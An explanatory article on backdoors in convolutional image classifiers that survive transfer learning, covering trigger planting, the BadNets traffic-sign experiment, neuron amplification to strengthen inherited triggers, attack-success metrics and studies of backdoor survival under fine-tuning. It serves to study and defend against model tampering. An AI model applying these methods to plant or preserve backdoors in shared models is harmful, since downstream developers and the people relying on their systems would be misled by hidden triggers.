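# Neural network backdoors inherited through reused convolutional layers, and how to detect them

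## Convolutional layers, transfer learning and backdoors

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to recognise images. It passes an image through a series of layers that do simple arithmetic on it, then produces a score for each possible class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on many example images and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Training from scratch takes a lot of images and computing time, so developers often copy most of the layers from a network that someone else has trained and train only a new final part. This is called transfer learning. The network that supplies the layers is the upstream model, and the one that receives them is the downstream model.

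Copied layers keep what they learned in the original model's training. That can include a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. The downstream model can still pass every ordinary accuracy test because the test images do not contain the pattern.

### What a convolutional layer computes

The basic operation is small enough to do by hand. A filter is a little grid of weights, often 3×3. Place it over one corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel value underneath, and add up the nine products. Then move the filter along by one pixel and do the same again, until it has covered the whole image. The Sobel filter, one of the standard edge detectors that Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, sets out, makes a good example. Here it is beside a strip of greyscale image that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

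```
filter            image
-1   0   1        10  10  10  90  90  90
-2   0   2        10  10  10  90  90  90
-1   0   1        10  10  10  90  90  90
```

Every pixel in the first three columns is 10, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter covers columns two to four. The top row now gives −10 + 90 = 80, the middle row gives twice that, and the bottom row gives 80 again, for a total of 320. The full row of outputs is 0, 320, 320, 0, with the large values where the brightness jumps. The same filter gives 0 everywhere on an image with a horizontal edge, because the left and right columns under it always match, so it detects only vertical edges.

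A convolutional layer adds a constant to each of these sums and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Mathematical convolution also flips the filter before sliding it, but deep-learning software skips the flip, which makes no difference when the weights are learned. Modern networks learn their filters through training instead of using ones designed by hand. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, demonstrates this with an edge detector whose two hand-designed weights are 1 and −1. The chapter starts with random weights and trains them using only an image and the desired edge map. After ten rounds, the weights are 1.04 and −0.93. Tampering with a learned filter is hard to spot because there is no specification to check the filter against.

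The grid of outputs from one filter is a feature map. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters and produces a map for each, and a filter in the next layer combines all of those maps. That filter might detect corners by giving a large output where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. Each added layer also widens the patch of image that can affect a single output, from 3×3 pixels after one layer of 3×3 filters to 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three. Later layers can therefore respond to curves, textures, and eventually things like wheels or eyes, although most filters deep in a network do not correspond to anything easily named. Many networks finish by averaging each of the last feature maps into one number, and these numbers are the image's features. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard designs used very often in backdoor research, produce 512 and 2,048 features.

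### The feature extractor, the head and four forms of reuse

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, divide a network into two components, and their notation is convenient:

F(x) = g(f(x))

Here x is an image, f is the feature extractor (also called an encoder) that turns it into features, and g is the classifier head that turns features into class scores. The head can be much smaller than the extractor. With 2,048 features and ten classes, a single-layer head has 20,490 parameters (2,048 × 10 weights plus ten biases), while the rest of a ResNet-50 has roughly 23.5 million.

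The head g receives only the features f(x), not the image. If f gives two images the same features, g must put them in the same class, however carefully the developer trains it. An attacker who controls f can exploit this by making f give an image with the trigger the features of a different class.

On reuse the old head normally goes, since the new task has different classes. What happens to f varies.

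| Form of reuse | Feature extractor f | Classifier head g |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers, new head | Every copied weight stays as it was | New; the only part that trains |
| Partial fine-tuning | Early layers stay frozen, later layers change | New; trains together with the later layers |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight can change, starting from its copied value | New; trains together with all of f |
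| Small added adapters (LoRA) | Copied weights stay frozen, but small trainable additions change what the layers output | New; trains together with the additions |

If the developer freezes the reused layers, the downstream model contains the upstream f unchanged, including the backdoor. If the developer fine-tunes only the later layers of f, whether the backdoor survives depends on where in f it is. Fine-tuning all of f can weaken or erase the backdoor. But the developer trains on clean images, on which the backdoor causes no errors, so the training does not specifically correct it.

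LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a layer's original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. Suppose the original weights form a 512×512 matrix W, with 262,144 entries. If the thin matrices are B (512×8) and A (8×512), the layer computes with W + BA, and training adjusts only the 8,192 entries in B and A, about 3% of the number in W. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) reports about 900,000 trainable weights with LoRA, against 87.2 million with full fine-tuning. DINOv2 is a transformer, not a convolutional network, but LoRA works on convolutional layers too. LoRA is attractive partly because a company can keep a single frozen network and attach a different small adapter for each task, but this also means that one compromised network can underlie all of them.

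A backdoor can also survive when a network is fine-tuned with an adapter. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18, then adapted the network to a ten-class digit task with LoRA, updating 2.54% of its weights. The adapted model classified 55% of triggered images as the attacker's class. This was a single run with one LoRA configuration, so it is little evidence of how often backdoors survive.

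### What a backdoor is, and who controls what

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers of this kind, describes a network that does well on most inputs, including the images a user holds back for testing, but goes wrong on inputs with a secret property chosen by the attacker. This property is called the trigger. One trigger in the paper was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. Gao and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as an administrator. A trigger can also be a faint pattern blended across the whole image or a slight geometric warp.

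T(x) denotes the image x with the trigger applied, and t denotes the target class, which the attacker wants the model to output. A backdoored model classifies x correctly but classifies T(x) as t, usually regardless of what x shows. In a class-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on images from certain classes, and in an untargeted one, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. Most research concerns targeted backdoors that work on every class. An inherited backdoor is one that enters a downstream model through copied weights, even though the developer's own training data are clean.

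The attacker and the developer may never have any contact. The attacker either trains a backdoored upstream model from scratch or downloads a popular clean model and retrains it with a backdoor, then publishes the result in an online repository, where the developer finds it. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the developer can check the model's accuracy on public or private validation images before adapting it. The developer then trains a new head, and perhaps some of f, on their own clean data. The attacker sees none of this and cannot influence it. Once the downstream model is in use, the attacker presents the trigger by putting a sticker on a sign or wearing the glasses.

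In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attacker must control the model's parameters at the start and some of the inputs at the end. They have to guess what the victim does in between. Gao and colleagues discuss an early attack on published models in which the attacker does not know the classes of the new task. If a victim reuses such a model for transfer learning, the trigger lowers the new model's accuracy but cannot make it predict a class the attacker chose. Jin and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who expects somebody to build a pneumonia detector, for example, and collects a few public chest X-rays to prepare. Published attacks differ a good deal in how much they assume the attacker knows, and a high success rate means less if it required detailed knowledge of the victim's task.

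### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. A backdoor that lowered it noticeably would give itself away. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class:

ASR = (triggered test images assigned to t) ÷ (all triggered test images)

Papers do not agree on which images belong in the count. Gao and colleagues include the whole test set, and so do Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) leaves out images that truly belong to the target class, as does *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026). Jin and colleagues report the ordinary ASR together with a stricter figure, the flip rate. An image counts as a flip only if it does not belong to t, the model does not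 assign it to t without the trigger, and the model does assign it to t with the trigger:

flip rate = (images that the trigger moves into t) ÷ (all images whose true class is not t)

The choice matters most when there are few classes. Suppose a model sorts tissue images into "tumour" and "no tumour" with 90% accuracy on each, the test set has 500 images of each, and the attacker's target is "no tumour". Even if the trigger has no effect, the model assigns 450 healthy images to "no tumour" correctly and 50 tumour images by mistake, so the ASR is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

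| Measure | Trigger has no effect | Trigger always works |
|---|---|---|
| ASR over all 1,000 images | 50% | 100% |
| ASR over the 500 tumour images | 10% | 100% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 90% |

The flip rate stops at 90% because the trigger cannot flip the 50 tumour images that the model already misclassified. The problem shrinks with more classes because, on a balanced test set, a useless trigger has an ordinary ASR of about one divided by the number of classes, or 10% with ten classes and about 2% with 45.

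Real results show the same effect. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on Camelyon17, a two-class set of lymph-node images, using a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. An older method, the latent backdoor attack, had a flip rate of only 1.89% despite an ordinary ASR of 57.02%. Their own attack had an ordinary ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%, so it clearly worked, though less well than the ordinary ASR suggests. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs in 21 classes, the two figures for their attack were much closer, at 94.11% and 87.46%. The latent attack scored 5.43% there, little more than the one in 21 expected from a trigger with no effect.

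A changed answer does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a large patch can cover the part of the picture that identifies the object, and a clean model may then change its answer too. The natural control is to test a clean model on the same triggered images. The formal definition in *BadNets* includes this comparison, counting a triggered input only if the backdoored model's answer differs from the clean model's.

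### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

Adversarial examples are easy to confuse with backdoors. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The model itself may not have been tampered with. The attacker computes the alteration to suit the model, usually separately for each image, whereas the maker of a backdoor first picks a convenient trigger and then makes the model react to it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model.

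Universal adversarial patches, single patterns that make a clean model misclassify many different images, are harder to distinguish from backdoors. Gao and colleagues call them "ghost" backdoors because they have the same effect although nobody planted them. They note that the attacker cannot choose what a universal patch looks like, since it depends on the model, and that it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger, especially when the attacker wants one particular class. The resemblance is a problem for any detector that searches for a pattern with backdoor-like effects, because a clean model may contain one.

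*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) offers some evidence that backdoors and ordinary adversarial vulnerability are distinct weaknesses within a model. In ResNet-18 networks with planted backdoors, a search for small alterations that caused any error found many, but the errors did not favour the backdoor's target class. For most images, then, the smallest change that causes an error does not lead to the backdoor's target, so a defender who finds that errors do not favour any class cannot conclude that the model is clean. A search aimed directly at the target class often reached it, but the results do not show whether it had found an equivalent of the real trigger or an unrelated adversarial example.

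Data poisoning means tampering with training data. It can create a backdoor if the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and labels them as the target class before the model is trained as usual. Other poisoning attacks have different aims. An availability attack makes the model worse overall, and NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few particular inputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such attacks from backdoors by whether the attacker must also alter inputs after training, as a backdoor requires because it has no effect without the trigger. With an inherited backdoor, any poisoned images were in the upstream training set, which the downstream developer may never have seen, so screening their own images for tampering won't find them.

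## What reusing pretrained layers saves

Many published upstream models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A developer who copies layers from these models can easily work out how much computing time this saves. How much the layers improve accuracy depends on the task and on how many images the developer has.

### Computing time

The ResNet-50 with a new ten-class head has 20,490 new parameters and about 23.5 million copied ones. If the copied layers stay frozen, training adjusts less than 0.1% of the model's parameters.

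Computation shrinks much less, because every image still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the head. For a ResNet-50, that takes about 4.12 billion operations per image, according to MMClassification's *Model Zoo Summary*, a list of the models in an image-classification software library. Suppose the developer has 10,000 images and goes through them 30 times, running one forward pass through the network per image each time. Training normally follows each forward pass with a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, because each layer has to calculate how the error depends on its weights and how it depends on its inputs. The second result is used in the preceding layer's calculations.

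| Method | Calculation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10,000 images × 30 × (1 + 2) | 900,000 |
| Frozen layers | 10,000 images × 30 × 1 | 300,000 |
| Frozen layers, stored features | 10,000 images × 1 | 10,000 |

Frozen layers need no backward pass because their weights do not change. They also produce the same features for a given image every time, so the developer can compute the features once, store them, and train the head on them. The features for 10,000 images take up about 82 megabytes, at four bytes per number. Computing the features and training the head then takes a ninetieth of the computation needed for full fine-tuning.

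These figures leave out the time spent reading images from disk and assume that each method needs the same 30 rounds. They also leave out the head, but training it for all 30 rounds takes less computation than five forward passes through the full network. A more serious limitation is that stored features rule out fresh augmentation, in which each image is randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured every time it is used. Each new version needs its features computed again, so the total goes back up to 300,000. The developer could instead store features for a few fixed variants. Adding a mirror image of each photograph, for example, would bring the total to 20,000.

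Storing features is common. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* stores them from six pretrained networks, and *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) stores them because its method has to refit the head many times. Birchfield stores the 512 features that a ResNet-18 produces for each of 30 training images and fits a linear head to them. This averaged 98.1% test accuracy over eight runs. Frozen layers from a small network trained on only a couple of thousand images reached 69.5%.

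Full fine-tuning itself takes much less computation than training from scratch. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), the convolutional network Inception v4 took an average of 26 rounds of training to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer when it started from ImageNet weights, and 444 when it started from random weights. At that ratio of 17 to 1, training the example's ResNet-50 from scratch would take about 15.3 million forward passes.

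### Which layers transfer

Copying layers is useful only if they work on tasks other than the one they were trained for. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this layer by layer. They split ImageNet at random into two tasks, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. Then they copied the first layer from network A, froze it, and trained the other seven on task B from random weights. They repeated this with the first two layers, the first three, and so on up to seven. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B. Because those layers had been trained on task B, a mismatch between tasks couldn't explain any drop in the control's performance.

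The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dipped slightly with three copied layers and fell further with four to seven. But the control also lost accuracy in the middle of the network, especially at layers four and five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training and new upper layers could not recover the fit. At layers six and seven the control's accuracy was nearly back to normal, so the remaining loss there came mainly from features specialised for task A.

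Accuracy fell much less when the two tasks were similar. With seven frozen layers, it fell 8% for the random split but 25% when one task consisted of man-made objects and the other of natural ones. Even layers from the dissimilar task did better than random filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance when used in three or more layers.

Training the copied layers on task B as well removed these losses. The resulting networks even beat the one trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Control networks that trained for just as long, but with layers copied from B, did not improve in this way. Some effect of the images from A therefore lasted through 450,000 further training steps in which every weight could change. This effect was helpful, and a backdoor might behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that full fine-tuning simply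 overwrites what the copied layers learned. The network is an old design, and each result comes from few runs because each run took nine and a half days on one graphics processor.

### When pretraining improves accuracy

Kornblith and colleagues ran a broader test of 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the new tasks, with a correlation of 0.99 when the copied layers were frozen and 0.96 when they were fine-tuned. Adding data augmentation did not change the findings for frozen layers.

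The correlation for frozen layers held only because the team had retrained all the networks with the same settings. With publicly released weights, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. The team traced the difference to pretraining choices such as label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened labels. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but their effect on the new tasks was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A developer who compares published models by their ImageNet scores can therefore miss large differences in their features, even when no attacker is involved.

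Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, although sometimes only slightly. On a set of 196 car models, Inception v4 reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On 100 types of aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has many images of cars but only ten broad car classes, which may be why its features helped so little with car models.

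The best-known case against pretraining comes from He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained object detectors, which have to locate things in an image as well as name them, on a dataset called COCO. The usual measure is average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections. After 180,000 training steps, a detector built on ResNet-50 scored 40.3 with ImageNet weights and 36.8 from scratch. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. The team then reduced the number of training images:

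| COCO training images | AP with ImageNet weights | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch matched pretraining with as few as 10,000 images, though at that size it took 220,000 steps instead of the 60,000 needed with pretrained layers. With 1,000 images it failed, scoring only 5.4 even with settings tuned for that case. The number of images needed also depends on what they contain. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but fewer objects in each, training from scratch never caught up.

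ImageNet's labels do not give an object's exact position, and He and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps less on tasks that require precise positions, such as detection. But in Kornblith and colleagues' classification tests, training from scratch on only 1,600 aircraft images also matched pretraining. *USB Gym* (2026), which tests systems that steer an ultrasound probe towards a target view, also found no detectable benefit from ImageNet weights in two ResNet-50 networks, though the test was too small to rule out a modest one.

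### Convolutional networks beside vision transformers

The main alternative to a convolutional network is now the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. Researchers call either kind of network a backbone when they reuse it as a feature extractor. Recent comparisons have produced conflicting results on which performs better.

*NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) compares backbones from DINOv3, a family of pretrained models that includes both convolutional networks and vision transformers, at detecting changes between aerial images. Scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true areas of change, where 1 is perfect. A large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.8515, while two vision transformers scored 0.8300 and 0.8330. The transformer with the lower score did worse even though it had trained on satellite images.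 In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a ConvNeXt also beat a vision transformer, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

On microscope images of single cells, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found no stable difference between two convolutional networks and four transformers over three runs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found transformers slightly better at object detection on ordinary images and clearly better on images unlike the training data, where only a ConvNeXt came close to them. So developers who choose a backbone for its accuracy still have good reasons to pick a convolutional one for some tasks.

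Download counts suggest that many people reuse pretrained convolutional networks, but the counts are unreliable. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, shows 20.8 million downloads for MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, in *timm Top-20 Fastest Models*. In early 2026, Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* ranked it sixth on the site, with 22.6 million downloads in a month. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) attributes 11.1% of downloads from the site's 50 most popular publishers to image classifiers, a category that includes transformers as well as convolutional networks.

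Download counts like these can mislead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) explains that outdated automatic software keeps downloading models from before 2023 without putting them to any meaningful use. This may account for much of MobileNetV3's total, since the model dates from 2019. A download also doesn't show whether anyone put a new head on the model. Developers still maintain and extend convolutional backbones, which is better evidence that the backbones remain in use. The release notes for *PyTorch Image Models* (timm), a widely used library, record a new family of convolutional backbones with ImageNet weights on October 9, 2026.

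### Little data and the inherited weights

A developer with little data has a particular reason to freeze the copied layers, because a network that can adjust 23.5 million weights to a few hundred images may memorise them instead of learning the task. Yosinski and colleagues give this as the usual reason for freezing, and Kornblith and colleagues found supporting evidence. With 47 to 800 training images in total, a new head on frozen features was at least as accurate as full fine-tuning.

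The choice that suits a small dataset also leaves an inherited backdoor intact. A developer with little data has few clean images to spare for testing the model or trying to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning.

But freezing is more accurate only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. On Kornblith and colleagues' full datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate in 179 of 192 cases, and it brought substantial gains even on the smallest one, which had 2,040 images of flowers. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark of satellite images, a fine-tuned model was still the most accurate with only 30% of the training data.

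Freezing can also fail badly when the new images look very different from the pretraining images. *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) trained networks to match microscope images to their metadata. A vision transformer with ImageNet weights ranked the right match first 82.8% of the time after full fine-tuning, but only 23.4% with its layers frozen. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 84.4%. To get a usable model, a developer here would have to change the inherited weights or could train a network from scratch.

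Many developers with more data will still freeze some or all of the copied weights, because freezing takes much less computation. He and colleagues note that people commonly freeze the first few layers even when they fine-tune the rest. Adding small adapters can recover much of the accuracy that freezing loses. *AdapterTune* (2026) tested them on frozen vision transformers and found an average gain of 14.7 percentage points over training only the head. The adapters also beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 settings, although all the methods shared one training recipe, which may not have suited full fine-tuning. On chest X-rays, however, LoRA adapters were less accurate than full fine-tuning in every comparison.

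## How an ordinary backdoor survives retraining of the classifier

The simplest backdoors aren't designed for transfer learning, so they link the trigger to the answer through the network's original classifier head. Replacing the head should break that link. Gu and colleagues tested this on traffic signs in 2017 and found that the trigger still caused errors, though far fewer than before they replaced the head.

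### The traffic-sign experiment

The experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector in which one stack of convolutional layers supplies features to two other parts. One proposes regions that may contain an object, and the other classifies each region using three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The training data were 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To plant a backdoor, the researchers added mislabeled copies of training images with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

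In one version of the attack, triggered signs were always labeled "speed limit", and the network misread 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. In another, each triggered sign got a random wrong label. That network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of triggered ones, compared with 90.0% and 82.0% for an honestly trained network. The transfer experiment appears to use the random-label version, since the paper follows that network's neurons into the new task. If so, the backdoor had no single target class that could be lost when the classifier was retrained.

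The team then simulated a developer who downloads the US network and adapts it to five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, widened the output from three classes to five, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with a US network that had no backdoor.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, triggered signs | Drop |
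|---|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

A developer choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on clean images would have picked the backdoored one. The square lowered the accuracy of the network without a backdoor by 2.5 points, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the other network's larger drop. The backdoored Swedish network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

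The trigger's effect varied by class. On mandatory signs, it cut the backdoored network's accuracy from 69.0% to 46.7%, and the honest network's from 55.3% to 50.5%. The two networks differed less on warning signs, because the honest network's accuracy also fell, by 17.3 points. The paper gives one figure per network without repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

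To see how the US traffic-sign network recognised the trigger, Gu and colleagues averaged the outputs of its last convolutional layer over clean images, then over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the other neurons behaved the same either way. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the team also found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, which they attribute partly to the signs appearing at many sizes and angles. It may detect the trigger by combining features over several layers.

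The same neurons responded to triggered Swedish signs. Retraining could not have changed them, since they were in the frozen part of the network.

The team then tried amplifying these neurons' output. Before passing on the US network, they multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by a factor k and, according to Gu and colleagues' 2019 journal version, scaled the biases too. After summing its inputs, each neuron only replaces negative values with zero, so this change makes its output k times as large. The team retrained a new Swedish network for each value of k.

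| k | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, triggered signs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

The paper describes k = 20 as giving a 25% drop on triggered images in exchange for a 3% drop on clean ones, without naming the baselines. The 25% matches the gap on triggered signs between the honest network (70.2%) and the amplified one (45.1%). The 3% matches only the drop on clean signs from k = 10 (71.3%) to k = 20 (68.3%). Accuracy on clean signs at k = 20 is 4.4 points below the honest network's 72.7% and 6.6 points below that of the unamplified backdoored network. The abstract says the network performs 25% worse when the trigger is present, which sounds like a comparison of one network with and without the trigger, but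 that gap is 23.2 points at k = 20 and 13.3 without amplification.

The falling clean accuracy also suggests that the neurons have nonzero outputs on some clean Swedish signs, since multiplying an output of zero by 100 would change nothing.

### A worked example with one linear layer

A head with a single linear layer is enough to show why retraining on clean images leaves the trigger some influence. The head gives each class a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results, then converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss function, the gradient for the weight that connects feature j to class c is

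gradient = (p − y) × f

where p is the predicted probability of class c, y is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 if not, and f is the value of feature j. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, set by the learning rate, from the weight.

Suppose a clean image of a warning sign has feature values 2, 1 and 0, and the third is a trigger feature that is zero on all clean images. The head gives "warning" a probability of 0.7. The gradients for the three "warning" weights are (0.7 − 1) × 2 = −0.6, (0.7 − 1) × 1 = −0.3, and (0.7 − 1) × 0 = 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first two weights rise by 0.06 and 0.03, and the third does not change. The trigger feature's weights get a zero gradient on every clean image, so they finish training at their random starting values.

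*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) gives a similar argument for a linear model trained further from its old weights. Training changes the model only in directions that occur in the new data, so the old link between trigger and class survives. A new head has no such link to preserve, so it keeps its random initial weights in the trigger's direction.

Suppose those numbers are −0.02 for "warning", 0.04 for "mandatory" and 0.01 for "information", and that the ordinary features of a warning sign give scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5.

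| Trigger feature | Score, "warning" | Score, "mandatory" | Score, "information" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | warning |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | warning |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | mandatory |

A weak trigger does not change the answer. A strong one outweighs the ordinary features, and the classifier picks the class with the largest random weight. Going from the second row to the third is the same as amplifying the trigger neuron with k = 10. The attacker cannot control which class is picked, because the weights are drawn at random on the developer's computer. With five classes, the attacker's preferred class would have the largest weight one time in five.

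Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step, would weaken this effect. After T steps of plain gradient descent, a weight with no gradient is down to

final weight = starting weight × (1 − learning rate × decay rate)^T

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, 61% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. With a learning rate of 0.001, 99.5% is left after 10,000 steps, so a short retraining at a low learning rate barely changes the weight. Decay shrinks the trigger weights of all classes by the same proportion, so the trigger still favors the same class but has to be stronger to change the answer. In the example, the answer changes once the trigger feature passes 50, and at 61% of the original weights it has to pass 82. Decay doesn't affect the frozen neurons that detect the trigger.

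The example assumes that the trigger only switches on a feature of its own. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *TrojanZoo* that triggers can also alter the ordinary features. They fitted new classifiers to backdoored feature extractors, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for both the original task and the new one. A BadNets-style backdoor had an ASR of 72.4% before retraining and 72.3% with a retrained head. Replacing the head with a random forest, a different kind of classifier, still gave 66.0%. Random trigger weights would favour the target class only about one time in ten, so the extractor must have been giving triggered images features much like those of the target class.

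That helps an attacker only if the new task contains the same class or a similar one. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regula Sub-rosa* that conventional methods tie the trigger to the final layer, which transfer learning replaces or modifies. Their attack instead ties the trigger to a chosen class's features in an earlier layer, so it steers the new model to that class.

### Tests on other tasks

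Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18. They then froze its layers and trained new heads on clean images from a range of datasets. The square caused more errors in these models than in models built from a clean ResNet-18. Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the original network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the new models. One would expect this if the new head discards the learned link to dogs and keeps only some sensitivity to the square.

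Sensitivity to patterns that nobody planted can carry over in the same way. When a chain-link pattern was overlaid on CIFAR-10 images, models built from an ordinary ImageNet network shifted their predictions towards one class, while models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not. The shift appeared both with frozen layers and with full fine-tuning. An ordinary network can produce this sensitivity, so it does not prove an attack.

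Matsuo and Takemoto (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images*, tested a larger change in subject matter. They planted a backdoor in ten ImageNet architectures, using a white 5×5-pixel square as the trigger and "tench", a fish, as the target class. Then they replaced the last layer and fine-tuned every layer on clean images from four new tasks, including detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and recognising emergencies in aerial photographs. The table gives the ASR for five of the architectures and, in brackets, the ASR for a model built from a clean network.

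| Architecture | Chest X-rays | Aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 100% (50.9%) | 99.3% (71.9%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.3% (53.5%) | 99.2% (70.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4% (50.2%) | 85.8% (71.5%) |
| VGG-16 | 56.9% (54.8%) | 69.6% (71.2%) |
| MobileNet | 50.2% (48.5%) | 72.8% (70.9%) |

The bracketed figures are high because half the X-rays and 72% of the aerial test photographs actually belong to the class being counted. Against that baseline, the backdoor clearly survived in the first three architectures and disappeared in the last two.

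Matsuo and Takemoto measured these success rates for whichever class the trigger favoured most in each finished model, not for a class chosen in advance. For X-rays, that class was "normal" with InceptionV3 but "pneumonia" with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. An attacker who wanted sick patients to pass as healthy would have succeeded with InceptionV3 and achieved the opposite with the other two. Replacing "tench" with other target classes in InceptionV3 changed the results little, which again suggests that the original target class stops mattering once the head is removed.

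A backdoor can survive even when every weight is free to change. A neuron that outputs zero on all clean images passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so training on clean images does not adjust them directly. This training can still disable the neuron by changing earlier layers that feed into it.

Matsuo and Takemoto suggest that backdoors last in large networks with spare capacity and fade in small ones. Parameter count cannot fully explain the difference, though, since VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and DenseNet-121 only about 8 million. Planting the backdoor raised the ImageNet error of the two VGG networks by around 20%, so those networks may already have been impaired before the transfer.

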